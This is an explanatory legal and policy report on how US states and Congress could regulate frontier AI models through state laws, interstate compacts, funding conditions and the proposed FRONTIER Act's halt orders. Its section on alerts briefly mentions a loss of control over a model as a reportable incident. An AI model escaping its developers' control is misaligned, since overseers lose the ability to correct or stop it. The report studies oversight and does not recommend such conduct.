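The California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Illinois law is largely similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but is the first to require independent audits. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, an Illinois developer must tell a public safety authority within 24 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

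These laws also cover some of what developers do internally. California's large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and Illinois requires developers' published plans to address such risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But none of the three states sets a test that a model must pass before release, or lets an official halt its training. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

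The simplest way for states to adopt common rules is to copy one another's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

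Copied laws can diverge, however, because each legislature can amend its own and each state's officials can interpret the same words differently. Copying also depends on local politics. Utah considered a similar bill in 2026, with the same revenue threshold and a 15-day reporting deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate.

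### When states need Congress's consent to a compact

An interstate compact is a contract between states that each also enacts as law. No member can change it alone, and the members can create a joint commission to run it. Article I of the Constitution forbids states from entering "any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power unless Congress consents. Read literally, this clause would cover even trivial arrangements, so the Supreme Court has interpreted it more narrowly.

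In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), Virginia challenged a boundary it had agreed with Tennessee 90 years earlier, arguing that Congress had never approved it. The Court found that Congress had consented by implication. It also said that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. For example, it said it would be absurd to make states threatened by cholera wait for Congress before joining forces against the disease.

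The Supreme Court applied this test to a standing body in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Several states had signed a compact creating a commission that audited large companies on their behalf and proposed common tax rules. Congress had not approved the compact, and companies facing audits sued. The Court upheld it because it gave the states no power they lacked separately, and because each state could reject the commission's rules and leave at any time.

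A commission that shared AI incident reports and proposed tests probably would not need Congress's consent. That is less certain for a commission whose tests every member had to apply, because the federal government could argue that a group of states was setting national policy on a technology with military uses.

Congress's consent to a compact would have an advantage even if the states did not need it. Under *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a compact that Congress approves becomes federal law if Congress could have legislated on the subject itself. But Congress normally consents through a law or joint resolution, which the president can veto.

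### Nurses and life insurance

The Nurse Licensure Compact, which covers more than 40 states and territories, shows that states can recognise each other's licences and share disciplinary records without adopting identical rules. A nurse with a multistate licence from her home state can work in any other member state, but must follow the law of the state where the patient is. Any member can stop her from practising on its territory, but only her home state can revoke the licence. Members report disciplinary action to a common database, so each state can check whether a nurse has been banned in another.

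The insurance compact goes further, because its commission writes rules. An insurer can file a life insurance product once with the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission and, after approval, sell it in the participating states. Two thirds of the members must vote for a new standard. It takes effect at least 90 days later in every member state that has not opted out.

The risk in this arrangement is that a court may not let the commission's standards override a state statute. In *Amica v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state legislature could not give an interstate agency that power. Colorado law allowed life insurers to refuse payment for a suicide only in a policy's first year, but the commission's standard allowed them to refuse for two. A man who held an Amica policy written to that standard died by suicide in the second year, and Amica refused to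 pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

The judgment binds only Colorado, and it leaves the commission's standards intact where they do not contradict a statute. But other state courts could follow it and limit what a commission may decide, much as EU courts limit agencies. If a state's AI statute fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations, a compact commission might be unable to lower it to 10^25. The drafters could avoid much of this problem by specifying in each statute what the tests must measure and leaving the technical details to the commission.

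It is unconfirmed whether anyone has formally proposed a compact on frontier AI. State lawmakers cooperate in looser ways, including through a national task force on state AI policy that has no legal powers. Its co-chairs are Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat.

### Federal money with conditions

Congress cannot order a state to pass or enforce a law, but it can pay the state to do so. Such payments are the American counterpart of EU incentive measures, except that Congress may use them to harmonize state laws.

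The leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), concerned a federal law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost. The Court held that a condition on federal funds must serve the general welfare, be stated clearly, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not require anything unconstitutional. Congress must also not put so much money at stake that the state has no real choice, and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

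In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven of the nine justices found that Congress had coerced the states. The Affordable Care Act threatened to take away all federal funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from states that refused to expand it. That funding made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. Under the ruling, Congress could withhold only the new money for the expansion from states that refused.

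Under these cases, Congress could safely offer each state a grant for an AI incident office if the state adopted a common reporting duty, but it could not threaten to withhold all of a state's federal Medicaid funding to get the same result.

President Trump has tried to use federal money to discourage state AI laws. His Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of BEAD, a federal broadband programme, that does not fund network construction. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

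The funding condition is legally weak. The power to attach conditions belongs to Congress, and the 2021 law that created the programme does not mention state AI laws, so a state could hardly have known about the condition when it joined. Congress had also refused to impose a similar condition in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The final version of that moratorium was a condition on broadband money.

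The order's results are mixed. It is unconfirmed whether any state has lost broadband funds because of it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois and Connecticut passed AI laws in 2026. But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued and before any court had ruled. The 2024 law dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring, so the case is weak evidence of whether frontier laws would survive a lawsuit. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the November elections left the order and the task force in place.

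### What Congress could impose directly

A federal statute can bind developers in all 50 states and displace, or pre-empt, state law. Congress would rely on its power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries. This power reaches further than Article 114 TFEU. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing, taken together, could affect the national market. Regulating a company that spends billions of dollars on chips and electricity for a training run would be much easier to justify, even if the company never sells the model.

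The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The biggest developers would also need a licensed private organisation to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

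The bill contains a real halt power, which covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most.
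3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that order only after a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but must obey it unless the court intervenes.

A developer that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days. People who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

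In return, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The text of Section 9 is less clear, because a state could argue that a duty it enacted in 2025 is not "new".

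Two other details favour developers. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would get a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, so state duties could disappear before federal ones replaced them. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models just as dangerous.

### Pre-emption after the November 2026 elections

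Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. To override a veto if every member votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House votes.

The elections have made broad pre-emption much less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* explains that Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that ten days later the full text was still unpublished and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.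 Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to pass lighter rules that the president would accept.

Supporters of one national rule argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different definitions of an AI product. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, says the cost falls hardest on small firms, which may withdraw from difficult states. CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-empting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on his own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

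Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and has not. A June draft would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). Fiefia, one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the draft, calls three years "a lifetime in AI", but he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

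The argument that state rules conflict is weak for frontier AI at present. The three state laws are nearly alike, and their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to comply. The argument would become stronger if states began to require different tests before release. A federal minimum that allowed stronger state laws would keep existing protections, but courts would have to decide which law is stronger. Neither would be plainly more protective if, for example, a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, while federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses.

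### Alerts, tests and halts in a federal system

State laws already require developers to report incidents, but other states may never see the reports. California's emergency office may pass them to the federal government but is not required to warn other states. A compact with a shared database, like the one for nurse licensing, could fix this without Congress's consent. The states would also need a broader definition of an incident. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would probably exclude the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. Until such a law passes, Congress can only request reports. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review.

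States could also require a common test before release. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state could similarly bar untested models from its market, wherever the developer trained them. Developers would find it hard to abandon California, so even a small compact that included California could set the test for the whole country. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessments of the largest developers but would not set a common pass mark, and its original version would probably stop states from adding one.

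Halt orders are harder for states. California could authorise an official to stop a dangerous project at a company based there, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. But the training may take place in a Texas data centre, and the company could argue that California was controlling conduct in another state. The company could also move. If Texas were willing to join, a compact between the states that host developers and those that host data centres would partly solve these problems.

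A federal statute avoids the problem of state borders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Both bills, however, leave the decision to a cabinet member. An administration that opposed restrictions on AI could choose not to use the power, and under the FRONTIER Act no other federal official could halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.
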